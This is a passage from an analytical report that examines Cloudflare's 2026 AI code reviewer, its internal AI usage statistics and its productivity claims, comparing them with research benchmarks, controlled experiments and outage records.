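| Codex | 224 | 4,411 | 5,019 | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| AGENTS.md | 18 | 2,675 | 4,185 | 6,878 | 0.3% |
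| Release | 19 | 321 | 405 | 745 | 2.6% |

These totals add up to 145,207, which is 13,896 fewer than the published total. The general reviewer that handles trivial changes has no row, so the missing findings may have come from it. The counts for the three tiers also fall short of the total number of reviews, but only by 548.

More importantly, Cloudflare says the security agent has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but the code quality agent's proportion in the table is more than twice that. The security agent ranks first only if warnings are included, with 51.5% of its findings rated critical or warning, compared with 48.6% for code quality.

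The table contains 7,425 critical findings, or about 240 a day. Cloudflare defines a critical finding as a problem that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, and its engineers surely weren't introducing that many. Some of the findings may be repeats, and many of the rest were probably either wrong or less serious than critical.

Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used "break glass" to override the reviewer only 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. This is weak evidence that the findings were right, because most merge requests never had a critical finding to overrule. The 288 overrides equal about 4% of the 7,425 critical findings. Engineers can also dismiss a finding they consider wrong more easily by replying "won't fix", and Cloudflare's published rules make no exception for critical findings. The low number does show that engineers rarely had to force a change past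 the reviewer.

Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy", but it has not published a false-positive rate (the share of findings that are wrong) or a count of the bugs the system missed. It could estimate how many findings engineers act on, because the system already tracks which ones they fix and which they dismiss. Counting missed bugs would take more work, because someone would have to trace later failures back to the merge requests that caused them and check what the system had flagged at the time.

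### Stricter enforcement by the summer

The reviewer later became a more important way of enforcing company rules. Reimann describes the procedure in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*. Each rule in the Codex uses either SHOULD or MUST. After the company approves a set of rules, the reviewer can report violations but cannot hold up a change for them. Once the company separately decides to enforce the set, a merge request that breaks a MUST rule loses its approval or is blocked. The delay gives teams time to adapt.

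Reimann counts close to 230,000 violations, of which almost 16,000, or 7%, led the reviewer to withhold approval. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) reported the same figures in August. Reimann gives inconsistent periods for the count: four months in one place, and the time since the Codex began "earlier this year" in another. Depending on which is right, the monthly rate was roughly three to six times the 9,654 Codex findings of the first month. The Codex was also growing and had passed 60 documents, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the code got worse.

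The meaning of the 16,000 figure is also unclear. Reimann's introduction calls these cases blocked merges, but the body of the post says the reviewer withheld approval, which is milder. In a separate post about its internal tools, Cloudflare attributes nearly the same totals to three agents combined, two of which review technical designs and incident reports instead of code.

Engineers complained about the delay. A review took only a few minutes, compared with hours of waiting for a colleague, but they had to submit a change, wait, fix it and submit it again. Cloudflare responded with a version of the reviewer that engineers can run on their own computers before submitting a change. It also moved some of the Codex rules into linters, simple programs that check code for fixed patterns in milliseconds. The ban on `.unwrap()` looks well suited to a linter, since finding the command takes no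 judgement. At the time of Reimann's post, the linter for TypeScript was in use and the one for Rust was still in development.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Cloudflare says its reviewer regularly struggles with three kinds of problem. It lacks the reasons behind a system's design, so it can't judge whether a change takes the architecture in the right direction. It can flag a change to the way one service talks to others, but can't confirm that all the other services have adapted. It also misses subtle concurrency bugs, which appear only when two operations run in a particular order. Cloudflare still wants human review for these and other reasons.

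The agent that reviews technical designs addresses part of the architectural problem because it checks plans before anyone writes code. It had reviewed almost 600 designs since the start of May. Reimann rates 6% of its findings as critical and 65% as major, but again doesn't report how many were correct.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested other AI reviewers on 174 bugs that the developers of open-source Python projects had eventually fixed. The AI agents reviewed the code change that had introduced each bug. The best agents found about a third of the bugs, and between 46% and 49% of the most serious ones.

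These bugs had all made it into the projects, so any human reviewers had presumably missed them. An AI reviewer that finds a third of the bugs people miss would be well worth having. However, Pereira and colleagues excluded bugs that a model classified as impossible to spot from the code, which made the test easier. The strongest model they tested as a reviewer was GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.4, the model Cloudflare was using in April.

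Their results also show why a low number of complaints from engineers is not enough to judge a reviewer. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Engineers who see mostly sensible comments cannot tell what the reviewer missed. Detection improved for all four models when the researchers had them criticise and revise their own reviews. This gives some support to Cloudflare's use of a coordinator, although the coordinator mainly filters what the specialists found and does not search the change again.

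Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, compared AI reviewers with people more directly. They collected 234 comments by human reviewers and, for each, wrote a test that the code would pass only after someone fixed the problem. An AI tool reviewed the original code, a coding agent changed the code based on that review, and the researchers ran the tests. Claude Code's reviews led to passes on 32.1% of the tests, while reviews by three other tools led to passes on 20.1% to 24.8%. Together, the four tools' reviews led to passes on 41.5%.

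Human reviewers score 100% on this benchmark by definition, because their comments serve as the correct answers. A tool gets no credit for finding a real problem that the human missed. When the researchers read 92 of the AI comments, they judged 84% useful. The tools and the people mostly found different problems, which is a good reason to use both. It is also a reason to combine different AI reviewers, as Cloudflare does, though its specialized reviewers share a few underlying models and may miss the same problems.

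Developers outside Cloudflare reject most of what AI reviewers propose. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Of 383 sampled AI suggestions that were rejected and had received a reply, 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so some rejected suggestions may still have been useful. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers left 60% to 70% of AI comments unresolved.

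Cloudflare's adoption rate may well be higher. In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers were most likely to accept human suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as its conventions or a recently renamed class. They adopted 75.8% of these, and AI agents hardly ever made any. The Codex and the AGENTS.md files give Cloudflare's agents this kind of knowledge. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 AI review tools varied widely in effectiveness. Short comments that included code were more likely to lead to changes, as were reviews that a person had requested. Cloudflare limits the number of findings, but its reviews start automatically rather than on request.

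Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what gets merged. Cloudflare's system does both. If it wrongly blocks a change, an engineer loses some time, but a human can overrule it. A wrong approval is more dangerous, because a busy colleague who sees that seven agents have passed a change may read it less carefully. Cloudflare has not published how long its human reviewers spend on a change, or how often they find a serious problem after the AI reviewer has approved it.

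## What the April 2026 usage figures count

Cloudflare's AI code reviewer sends millions of requests to language models each month without anyone typing a question, and at least some of them are in the usage totals that the company published in April 2026. A large total therefore doesn't have to mean that staff used the tools heavily. The totals also cover different periods and count different things. Thakur and colleagues published these:

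| Figure | Period they give |
|---|---|
| 3,683 active users (93% of research and development, 60% of the company) | "Last 30 days" in one place, 5 February to 15 April in another |
| 47.95 million AI requests or messages | The same two periods |
| 295 teams | The same two periods |
| 27.08 million OpenCode messages and 434,900 Windsurf messages | 5 February to 15 April |
| 20.18 million AI Gateway requests and 241.37 billion tokens | Last 30 days |
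| 14.68 million requests, divided by model provider | Last month |
| 5.47 million requests and 24.77 billion tokens from the AI code reviewer | Last 30 days |
| 51.83 billion tokens on Workers AI | Last 30 days |

Some of these numbers conflict. The copy of the post in Cloudflare's own news feed has the same numbers and captions, so the conflicts did not come from copying errors by other websites.

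### Thirty days or seventy

Any daily average depends on the period chosen. The 47.95 million requests come to 186 a day for each user over the 70 days from 5 February to 15 April, but would come to 434 over 30 days.

The longer period is probably right, partly because it has exact dates and partly because OpenCode's 27.08 million messages seem too many for one month. OpenCode sends all its model traffic through AI Gateway, which handled 20.18 million requests from all sources in 30 days. If each message is one request, OpenCode couldn't have sent 27.08 million in the same 30 days. Spread evenly over 70 days, its messages come to 11.6 million a month, well below the gateway's total.

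This argument depends on what counts as a message, which Thakur and colleagues don't define. They call the 47.95 million "AI requests" at the start of the post and "AI messages" at the end. A message could be the engineer's question, the model's answer or the output of a tool, so a single request might produce two or more messages. At two per request, OpenCode's 27.08 million messages would represent only 13.5 million requests, which would fit into 30 days. The exact dates are therefore better evidence.

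The 93% also depends on the length of the period counted. Anyone who used a tool in the last 30 days also used one in the last 70, so a longer period can only raise the share of users or leave it the same. If the 93% covers ten weeks, the share for a typical month was probably a little lower.

The total averages 685,000 messages a day over 70 days. In their letter of 7 May, Prince and Zatlyn wrote that employees ran "thousands of AI agent sessions each day". Even at 10,000 sessions a day, each session would average nearly 70 messages, most of them generated by the agent.

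A typical user's daily count could also be far from the average of 186 messages. If a tenth of the users, 368 people, left agents running on long tasks and accounted for 90% of the messages, each of them would generate about 1,675 a day, and each of the other 3,315 users about 21. The total and the average would be the same if everyone used the tools equally. Cloudflare hasn't published a median, which would help to distinguish these cases.

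### Who counts as a user

The 93% figure is the proportion of research and development staff who used at least one AI coding tool during the period. It does not measure how much of Cloudflare's code AI wrote or how much of the engineering work agents did, and Thakur and colleagues give no figure for either. There is no published minimum level of use, so someone who asked a tool a single question in February may have been counted.

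Thakur and colleagues write of "3,600+ internal users using AI coding tools daily", but they are probably using "daily" loosely to mean "regularly". Read literally, the phrase would mean that almost everyone who used the tools at all in the ten weeks used them every day, yet some must have been on holiday or ill, and most presumably take weekends off. Cloudflare could settle this by publishing the number of users on an average working day. It has the data for OpenCode at least, because its proxy attaches a user's identifier to each request.

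The count of 295 teams seems to have an equally low threshold, since the table describes them as teams "with AI activity", and one active member may be enough. Cloudflare's software catalogue lists 375 teams, so about 79% of them had some activity and 80 had none. If nearly everyone in research and development used the tools, most of those 80 teams were probably in other departments. The two counts may also use different lists of teams.

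The company-wide figure of 60% depends on how many people work at Cloudflare, and the company has given several numbers:

- **31 December 2025:** 5,156 full-time employees, according to Cloudflare's annual report, plus an unstated number of contractors and consultants.
- **31 March 2026:** about 5,500, the total head count that Seifert gave on Cloudflare's May earnings call.
- **20 April 2026:** about 6,100 "total employees", the number that Thakur and colleagues use to calculate the 60%.

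The 6,100 probably includes contractors and other people with company accounts. Hiring can't explain the difference of about 600 between the end of March and 20 April. If the first two counts use the same definition, Cloudflare had added only about 344 people in the whole first quarter. The software catalogue has even more users, 6,389.

Including contractors in the total makes Cloudflare's adoption look lower. The 3,683 users are 60% of that total, compared with 67% of the 5,500 people counted without contractors. But if some of the users are contractors, the total should include contractors too, and 60% is the fairer figure.

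### The size of research and development

Thakur and colleagues don't say how many people work in research and development, so readers can't tell how many of the company's 3,683 users work elsewhere. If research and development has 2,000 people, 93% of them is 1,860. The other 1,823 users would then be among the remaining 4,100 employees, so 44% of the staff outside research and development would use AI coding tools. The table below repeats the calculation for three possible sizes of the research and development organization.

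| People in research and development | Users there (93%) | Users elsewhere | Share of other staff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,308 | 1,216 | 2,467 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1,860 | 1,823 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 2,790 | 893 | 29% |

The organization can't have more than about 3,960 people, because 93% of any larger number would exceed the total number of users.

The smallest size in the table, 1,308, is probably too low. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas used LinkedIn profiles to count Cloudflare's engineering staff, and found 1,308 before the job cuts of May 2026 and 1,894 afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026). Prince reviewed and confirmed the analysis. However, LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of who works where, and a research and development organization usually includes people who don't call themselves engineers. According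 to Cloudflare's annual report, its research and development organization designs, develops, tests and delivers both its network and its products. That organization's staff also grew by 22% in 2025.

Cloudflare's spending suggests that 3,000 is too high an estimate of its research and development staff. Seifert reported research and development expenses of $101.5 million for the first quarter of 2026, excluding pay in shares, which is about $406 million a year. For 3,000 people, that would be $135,000 each for salary, benefits, equipment and a share of overheads, which looks low for a technology company with about half its staff in the United States. For 2,000 people, it would be $203,000 each. This check is rough because companies can record some engineers' pay under other headings, but it makes a staff of about 2,000 more likely.

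At that size, nearly half of the people using "AI coding tools" worked outside research and development, and many of them probably weren't writing software. An agent such as OpenCode can also use the company's MCP connections to search documents, summarise tickets or pull figures from internal systems. Prince told investors in May that employees "from HR to marketing" were using AI in their work. The company-wide 60% is therefore better read as the share of staff who use agents and similar tools for any purpose.

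The 93% may include people who use AI coding tools for work other than coding. For example, a product manager in research and development who has an agent summarise customer complaints would count as a user.

### Where the requests came from

OpenCode and Windsurf together account for 27.5 million of the 47.95 million messages. The other 20.4 million, or 43%, have no named source. Thakur and colleagues mention "other MCP-compatible clients" but don't say how many people use them.

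Some of these messages may have come from the AI code reviewer. At its reported rate of 5.47 million requests in 30 days, it would have made about 6.7 million between 10 March, when its published data begin, and 15 April. That would be a third of the unexplained messages. But the reviewer runs on OpenCode, so Cloudflare may already have counted its messages under that name.

Double counting could also explain the remaining 20.4 million, which is very close to the 20.18 million requests that AI Gateway handled in a month. Adding the gateway's total to the messages recorded by OpenCode and Windsurf gives 47.7 million, 0.5% below the published figure. That sum would count much of OpenCode's traffic twice, once in OpenCode and once at the gateway, and would mix a 30-day count with a 70-day one. The match could easily be a coincidence. Cloudflare could rule out double counting by publishing the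 missing rows of its table.

The gateway figures are easier to explain. In the breakdown by provider, 13.38 million requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and 1.3 million to Workers AI, for a total of 14.68 million. That is 5.5 million fewer than the gateway's total. The reviewer made 5.47 million requests, almost exactly the missing number:

| Source | Requests in a month |
|---|---:|
| Breakdown by provider | 14.68 million |
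| AI code reviewer | 5.47 million |
| Sum | 20.15 million |
| Published gateway total | 20.18 million |

This suggests that the breakdown by provider covers the staff's own use of OpenCode, and that the reviewer accounts for the rest. If so, about 27% of the gateway's requests were automatic. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Thakur and colleagues don't describe the figures this way.

A caption in the same post seems to contradict it. Under a screenshot of the gateway's OpenCode page, Thakur and colleagues give 688,460 requests and 10.57 billion tokens per day. Over 30 days, that would be 20.7 million requests and 317 billion tokens. The request total is far more than the 14.68 million in the breakdown and slightly more than the whole gateway handled, and the token total exceeds the whole gateway's 241 billion. So the caption can't describe an average day in the same month.

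The caption's figures could describe an average working day. At 688,460 requests a day, it takes 21.3 days to reach 14.68 million, and a 30-day period usually has 20 to 22 working days. The token counts give a similar result, since subtracting the reviewer's 24.77 billion tokens from the gateway's total leaves 216.6 billion, or 20.5 days at the caption's rate. The caption also mentions four providers, the same number as in the breakdown.

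The number of requests alone is weak evidence, because 688,460 is also close to the gateway's daily average (673,000) and to the 47.95 million messages divided by 70 days (685,000). The average request size is more useful. It is about 15,400 tokens in the caption, compared with 12,000 for the whole gateway and 14,700 for the gateway without the reviewer. The caption therefore fits the traffic without the reviewer better, which supports the estimate of 27%.

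Cloudflare counted 131,246 reviews in a 30-day period that largely overlaps with this one, which works out to about 42 requests per review. The average merge request gets 2.7 reviews, so an engineer who proposes one change sets off more than 100 requests without typing a question. If engineers open more merge requests, the company's AI usage rises even if nobody uses a coding agent more often.

Other software at Cloudflare, including the program that drafts AGENTS.md files, calls models without a person asking. If those requests passed through the gateway, the automatic share was probably higher than 27%.

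Adding the reviewer to the breakdown by provider would also raise the share of requests handled by Workers AI, Cloudflare's own service, from 8.84% to about 10.5%. Thakur and colleagues write that Workers AI handles about 15% of the reviewer's traffic, which would be roughly 820,000 more requests. Outside companies' models would still handle the great majority of all requests.

Cloudflare's statement that "every LLM request routes through AI Gateway" is harder to check. It is true of OpenCode, but Windsurf and the other clients apparently didn't use the proxy yet, and Thakur and colleagues don't explain how those clients reached their models. If any of them connected directly, the gateway's count of 20.18 million requests leaves out some staff use, and the reviewer's share of all requests would be below 27%.

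### What the token totals include

Most of the 241.37 billion tokens that passed through the gateway in a month were input to the models. Thakur and colleagues report 51.47 billion input tokens and 361 million output tokens for Workers AI, or about 143 input tokens for each output token. Much of the input is earlier conversation that the agent's software sends again. The output includes search commands, explanations and review comments as well as code. A company could double its token total by giving its agents longer instructions, without producing more software.

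Two of the token figures conflict with others. The first is for a security agent that runs on Kimi K2.5 and processes more than 7 billion tokens a day. Over 30 days, that is more than 210 billion tokens, over four times the 51.83 billion that Thakur and colleagues report for all of Workers AI. They also convert the agent's use into an annual cost, so the daily figure is evidently a sustained rate rather than the total for one unusually busy day.

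The 51.83 billion may cover only the engineering tools described in the post, with the security agent on a separate account. This seems more likely than the agent having started late in the period, because the 7 billion figure comes from Cloudflare's March announcement of Kimi K2.5, when the agent was already running. If the accounts are separate, the April totals leave out at least one very large internal user of AI and understate how much AI the company runs.

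The other conflict is over how many tokens the AI code reviewer processed. Thakur and colleagues report 24.77 billion in 30 days. In the companion post published the same day, Cloudflare gives about 120 billion for 10 March to 9 April. The periods can differ by only a week or two, far too little to explain a fivefold difference.

Prompt caching probably explains most of the gap between 120 billion and 24.77 billion tokens, because Cloudflare includes reused text in the larger figure. Its figures for the separate agents add up to 118.7 billion tokens, of which 84.2 billion were reused. Without the reused tokens, the total is 34.6 billion. This is much closer to 24.77 billion but still 40% higher, so the two posts must also differ in some other way in how they count.

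The token figures in the companion post are also inconsistent. Another table divides the same tokens by model, and its figures add up to 107.4 billion, 11.3 billion fewer than the total by agent.

Because of these differences, the reviewer's share of all tokens is uncertain. It is about 10% of the gateway's total based on the 24.77 billion figure, or half based on the 120 billion figure. The 10% is the better comparison, since Thakur and colleagues give the 24.77 billion and the gateway's total in the same post and probably took them from the same system. If that system leaves out reused text, the models handled considerably more than 241 billion tokens in the month.

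These conflicts don't affect the 93%, which is based on a count of people, not traffic. But they make the traffic totals a poor basis for comparing Cloudflare with another company, or with itself at a later date, unless both totals use the same unit and treat reused text the same way.

### The rise to 97%

Prince gave investors a newer figure of 97% on Cloudflare's earnings call on 7 May 2026, 17 days after the April report. He did not give the period it covered, the number of users or the minimum amount of use needed to be counted.

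In an organization of 2,000 people, the increase from 93% to 97% is 80 people, and in one of 3,000 it is 120. Some of them may have started using the tools, but the share could also have risen because of how Cloudflare counts users. For example, if it includes everyone who has used a tool since 5 February, the number of users can only grow, even if no more people use the tools in any given week.

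Staff departures could have had the same effect. Cloudflare announced its job cuts on the day of the call, and Prince didn't say whether the 97% included the people who were leaving. In a group of 2,000 with 140 non-users, the departure of 82 non-users would raise the share from 93% to 97%. There is no evidence that this happened, and Cloudflare may well have calculated the figure before the cuts.

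A measure this close to 100% can't show much further growth. Prince said on the same call that Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months. That increase must have come largely from heavier use by people and automatic systems rather than from the last few engineers to try the tools. To track further change, Cloudflare would have to report another measure, such as how many people use agents on a normal working day or how many merged changes an agent drafted.

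The April percentages describe a noticeably larger workforce than the 4,700 employees Cloudflare had at the end of June, after the cuts (Cloudflare, 2026). In their prepared remarks to investors in August, Prince and Seifert gave no new figure for the share of staff using AI coding tools.

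## Whether the tools raised output

Cloudflare has published one measure of its engineers' output, the number of merge requests. Thakur and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the four-week average had risen 55%, from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700. In the week of 23 March, engineers and automatic programs together opened 10,952 merge requests, nearly double the level in the fourth quarter of 2025.

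### How solid the count is

The AI code reviewer's data provide a partial check. The reviewer processed 48,095 merge requests in its first published month, or about 10,900 a week, so the peak is believable. The average of 8,700 is harder to reconcile with the reviewer's total, which implies that a typical week was as busy as the peak. If the four weeks behind that average include the peak week, the other three averaged only about 7,950.

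If the average leaves out abandoned merge requests, it would cover about 80% of those the reviewer saw. The 8,700 may also come from a slightly earlier date, because a four-week average lags behind a fast rise. Neither explanation casts much doubt on the recent numbers. But the reviewer's published data begin on 10 March, so they can't confirm the starting figure of 5,600.

The starting figure for weekly merge requests may be unusually low because it comes from the fourth quarter of 2025. That quarter included the Christmas holidays, and after the outage of 5 December Cloudflare announced that it was locking down changes to its network until it had better safeguards. If a normal week that autumn had 6,500 merge requests, the rise to 8,700 would be 34% instead of 55%.

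Hiring explains little of the increase. Seifert said on Cloudflare's May earnings call that most of the first quarter's new hires were in sales. Even if half of the roughly 344 additional staff had joined a 2,000-person research and development organization, merge requests per person would still have risen by about 43%.

### From merge requests to productivity

Thakur and colleagues call the effect on the speed of development "clear". To get from the merge-request count to that conclusion, a reader has to accept four things:

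- People, not automatic programs, opened most of the additional merge requests.
- The average merge request contained as much useful work as before.
- The additional changes were good enough to keep.
- The AI tools caused the increase.

Automatic programs certainly opened some of them. The program that drafts AGENTS.md files opened merge requests in about 3,900 repositories, but Cloudflare hasn't published the dates. The effect on the weekly average depends on how quickly it worked:

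| Period in which the program opened 3,900 merge requests | Per week | Share of the weekly rise of 3,100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eleven months | about 80 | 3% |
| Ten weeks | 390 | 13% |
| Four weeks | 975 | 31% |

If the program had opened them all in the week of 23 March, they would make up 36% of that week's record. Other merge requests may have been automatic too. Many companies use programs that propose updates to outside software packages, and one of the project's aims was to spread changes across thousands of repositories. One decision to replace a library could produce hundreds of nearly identical merge requests, which may save a lot of tedious work but aren't hundreds of separate achievements.

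If the average merge request had shrunk by 36%, the 55% rise in their number would have meant no increase in the total amount of code changed. Cloudflare's engineers had a reason to make smaller changes once the AI reviewer arrived, because there is less need to bundle several fixes together when a first review takes under four minutes instead of hours. On the other hand, coding agents can write long changes quickly, and about 60% of the reviewer's runs in its first month were full reviews, which are mostly for changes of more than 100 lines. The 55% figure could therefore understate the growth in code as easily as overstate it.

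More code also doesn't always mean more useful work. Suppose an engineer merges a faulty change, a colleague reverses it, and the engineer submits a corrected version. That adds three merge requests to the count for one improvement. If one in ten improvements went this way, 1,000 improvements would take 1,200 merge requests, so a decline in quality would look like a rise in output. Cloudflare has not published how many changes it reversed, how many defects it found, or how many features it delivered. A decline in quality is a real risk, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that open-source code became harder to follow after developers adopted agents.

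The increase coincided with the repair work after the 2025 outages, which Cloudflare says lasted "two and a bit quarters" and ended in April 2026. Teams moved their configuration changes to Snapstone, a new system that releases them gradually. They also removed unnecessary dependencies between programs, built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and set reliability targets for every service. Work like this produces many small changes in many repositories. But the repairs took priority over other projects, so some of these merge requests must have replaced ones those projects would have produced. Engineers probably used agents for the repairs too, which would make the effects of the repairs and the AI tools hard to separate.

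Cloudflare could have learned more by comparing its teams. Its proxy records each person's OpenCode use, so it could check whether merge requests rose most in the teams that adopted agents fastest. This comparison would be imperfect because the early adopters may already have been the most productive engineers. Introducing the tools to teams in random order would have addressed this. With adoption at 93%, it is too late to do that for the basic tools, but Cloudflare could still do it for new ones, such as the agents it plans to run entirely in the cloud.

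### An outside measure of Cloudflare's public code

Cloudflare develops some of its software in public repositories, so outsiders can measure part of its output. In *Cloudflare — Engineering Performance*, the analytics company Navigara tracks ten of these repositories and scores the work in them using its own unit. The average score rose from 0.42 per engineer per month in early 2025 to 3.21 in early December 2026, while the number of active engineers fell from 123 to 94.

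The timing supports Cloudflare's merge-request figures, because two separate sources show a jump in the same quarter. The total score fell by 3% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then rose by 66% in the first quarter of 2026, or about 57% per person after allowing for a few more active engineers. That is close to the 55% figure for merge requests, presumably by chance, since the score and the merge-request count measure different things. The mass production of AGENTS.md files on Cloudflare's internal code platform can't explain the jump in public repositories.

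Navigara also compares Cloudflare with other projects, which Cloudflare itself doesn't do. Navigara's index of 500 open-source projects stood at 6.96 in December. Cloudflare was 56% below the index at the start of the series and 54% below it at the end, so the index must have risen about sevenfold too. Few of those projects can have had anything like Cloudflare's proxy, tool portal and Engineering Codex, so the most likely causes of the rise are ones the projects share: better models, better coding agents, or a score that goes up when agents write a lot of code. The comparison shows no advantage from Cloudflare's own layer of tools, at least in its public code.

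The sevenfold rise is not typical of Cloudflare's engineers, because much of it came from one repository, a toolkit for building AI agents. That repository had only four active engineers but accounted for 433 of the roughly 909 points in the latest 90 days. Without it, the average would be about 1.7 points per engineer, or four times the early 2025 level. Tests made up 52% of the toolkit's score and 40% of the score for all ten repositories. Tests are valuable, but an agent can produce them in bulk, and adding more does not necessarily make a product better.

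The amount of work in these ten repositories probably grew a great deal, mostly from the start of 2026. Navigara's total score also rose by 28% in the third quarter, after the job cuts, even though the number of active engineers fell from 139 to 100. Navigara calculates that the 94 engineers now deliver as much as 720 would have in early 2025. This is true only if its score measures value, and the output of 626 extra engineers would presumably have visible results beyond the score.

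### Prince's claim of 100-fold gains

Prince described much larger gains than 55%. On Cloudflare's earnings call of 7 May, he said the company had used AI cautiously until a "tipping point" in November 2025, after which it began to see "team members that were 2, 10, even 100 times more productive" than before.

Most of his evidence was about use: growth of more than 600% in three months, 97% adoption in research and development, and AI review of all the company's contributions to production code. On output, he said the company had never seen such a quarterly increase in "new code generated, bugs squashed, and technical backlog burned down". He gave no figures for these, and no example of a person whose output had grown 100-fold.

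Such people must be rare. In an organization of 2,000, if 20 people became 100 times more productive and nobody else changed, total output would almost double. Cloudflare's merge requests rose by 55%, and about 11 such people would be enough to produce that increase. Merge requests are a poor measure of output, as explained above, but if large numbers of engineers had become ten times more productive, the count would probably have risen much more. Prince may have meant that certain tasks went 100 times faster. That is plausible for a task like searching thousands of repositories for an outdated function, but it doesn't show how much more an engineer gets done in a week.

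He and his staff reported that AI use rose by more than 600%, to over seven times its earlier level, while merge requests rose by about half. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the added use came from outside engineering, but each merge request probably still involved several times as much AI use as before. Engineers may have been giving agents harder work, or the agents may have been making more AI requests for the same work.

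The November date doesn't stand out in the published figures. November is in Thakur and colleagues' baseline quarter, and Navigara's score for the public repositories fell slightly then. Perhaps a few teams changed how they worked in November and the rest followed over the winter. The lockdown in December could also have hidden an early increase.

Cloudflare has said little about engineering output since then. In their prepared remarks on the August earnings call, Prince and Seifert reported record numbers of new customers but gave no figures for merge requests, defects or features. Revenue is a poor substitute for those figures because it can rise when customers buy more of a company's existing products. MarketWatch attributes Cloudflare's rapid revenue growth in the third quarter to demand for AI security products.

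### What controlled experiments found

Experiments can separate the effect of the tools from everything else that changes at a company. The best-known experiment is by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers do 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

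The slowdown is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their mistake about their own speed is still relevant. They were experienced and were judging work they had just finished, yet they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. An executive's second-hand impression of who has become ten times more productive deserves at least as much caution.

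In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. It published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers who had taken part in the first experiment finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new participants finished them 4% faster. Both results were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

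Cloudflare's engineers would have had to spend about 36% less time on each merge request to complete 55% more of them in the same hours. A saving of 18% would allow 22% more. Cloudflare's figure could still be right, because its engineers had newer models by March 2026 and people can run several agents at once, which an experiment that times one task after another doesn't measure well.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) measured the number of completed changes, as Cloudflare did. It combined three randomized experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to GitHub Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. These developers worked on private code in large organizations, as Cloudflare's do, so the result should apply better to Cloudflare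 than one from volunteers on open-source projects. The main difference is that Copilot at the time mostly suggested the next few lines and was far weaker than OpenCode with a 2026 model.

Sarkar (2025) studied agents more directly in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*. After the code editor Cursor made its agent the default, organizations that already used Cursor merged 39% more changes each week, relative to the trend at organizations that didn't use it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise significantly. The organizations had chosen to use Cursor, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but the study has a comparison group and a check on quality, which Cloudflare's figures lack.

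Given these results, a real increase at Cloudflare is more likely than not. If the tools raised merge requests per person by roughly a quarter to a half, that would fit both the research and the company's own count, after allowing for AGENTS.md files and a low starting point. None of this research measures whether Cloudflare's customers got a quarter to a half more useful software.

### Reliability since the increase

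Prince expected AI to make software more reliable as well as faster to write. On the May call he predicted a "massive uptick in reliability" across the industry, because every change could now have a "tireless and uncorrelated set of eyes" on it. He was optimistic to call them uncorrelated, since Cloudflare's coding agents and its AI reviewer use models from the same few companies and may share blind spots.

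The first large failure during the rise in merge requests came on 20 February 2026, before the reviewer's published data begin. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to other networks. Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of these blocks by mistake, and some customers' services became unreachable. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the mistake to a change in how the company manages such addresses.

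Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, explains that a program was supposed to send a server a request for only the blocks waiting for deletion. It sent the filter's name, `pending_delete`, without the value `true`. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, which the program then started deleting. Hochstein also notes that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the outage. An AI reviewer might have missed this bug because it arose from how two programs worked together, and Cloudflare says its reviewer handles such cases poorly.

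Cloudflare's list of incident reports includes two smaller failures in January, an automated routing error in Miami on 22 January and a change to its 1.1.1.1 address-lookup service that stopped some customers' software from finding websites. The copy of the list stored in August showed no incident after April, but this doesn't show that there were none, because the list also leaves out the February outage.

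Two companies that track Cloudflare's public status page give a fuller count, though both include many minor problems. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* begins in April 2026:

| Month in 2026 | Incidents | Share of hours with an open incident |
|---|---:|---:|
| April | 89 | 41% |
| May | 85 | 79% |
| June | 89 | 71% |
| July | 95 | 32% |
| August | 78 | 32% |
| September | 92 | 76% |
| October | 101 | 69% |

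The monthly count hardly changed, averaging 88 from April to June and 90 from August to October. It shows no sign of the improvement Prince predicted, or of a sharp decline. The share of hours with an open incident varies widely, and one or two long-running minor problems could determine a month's figure.

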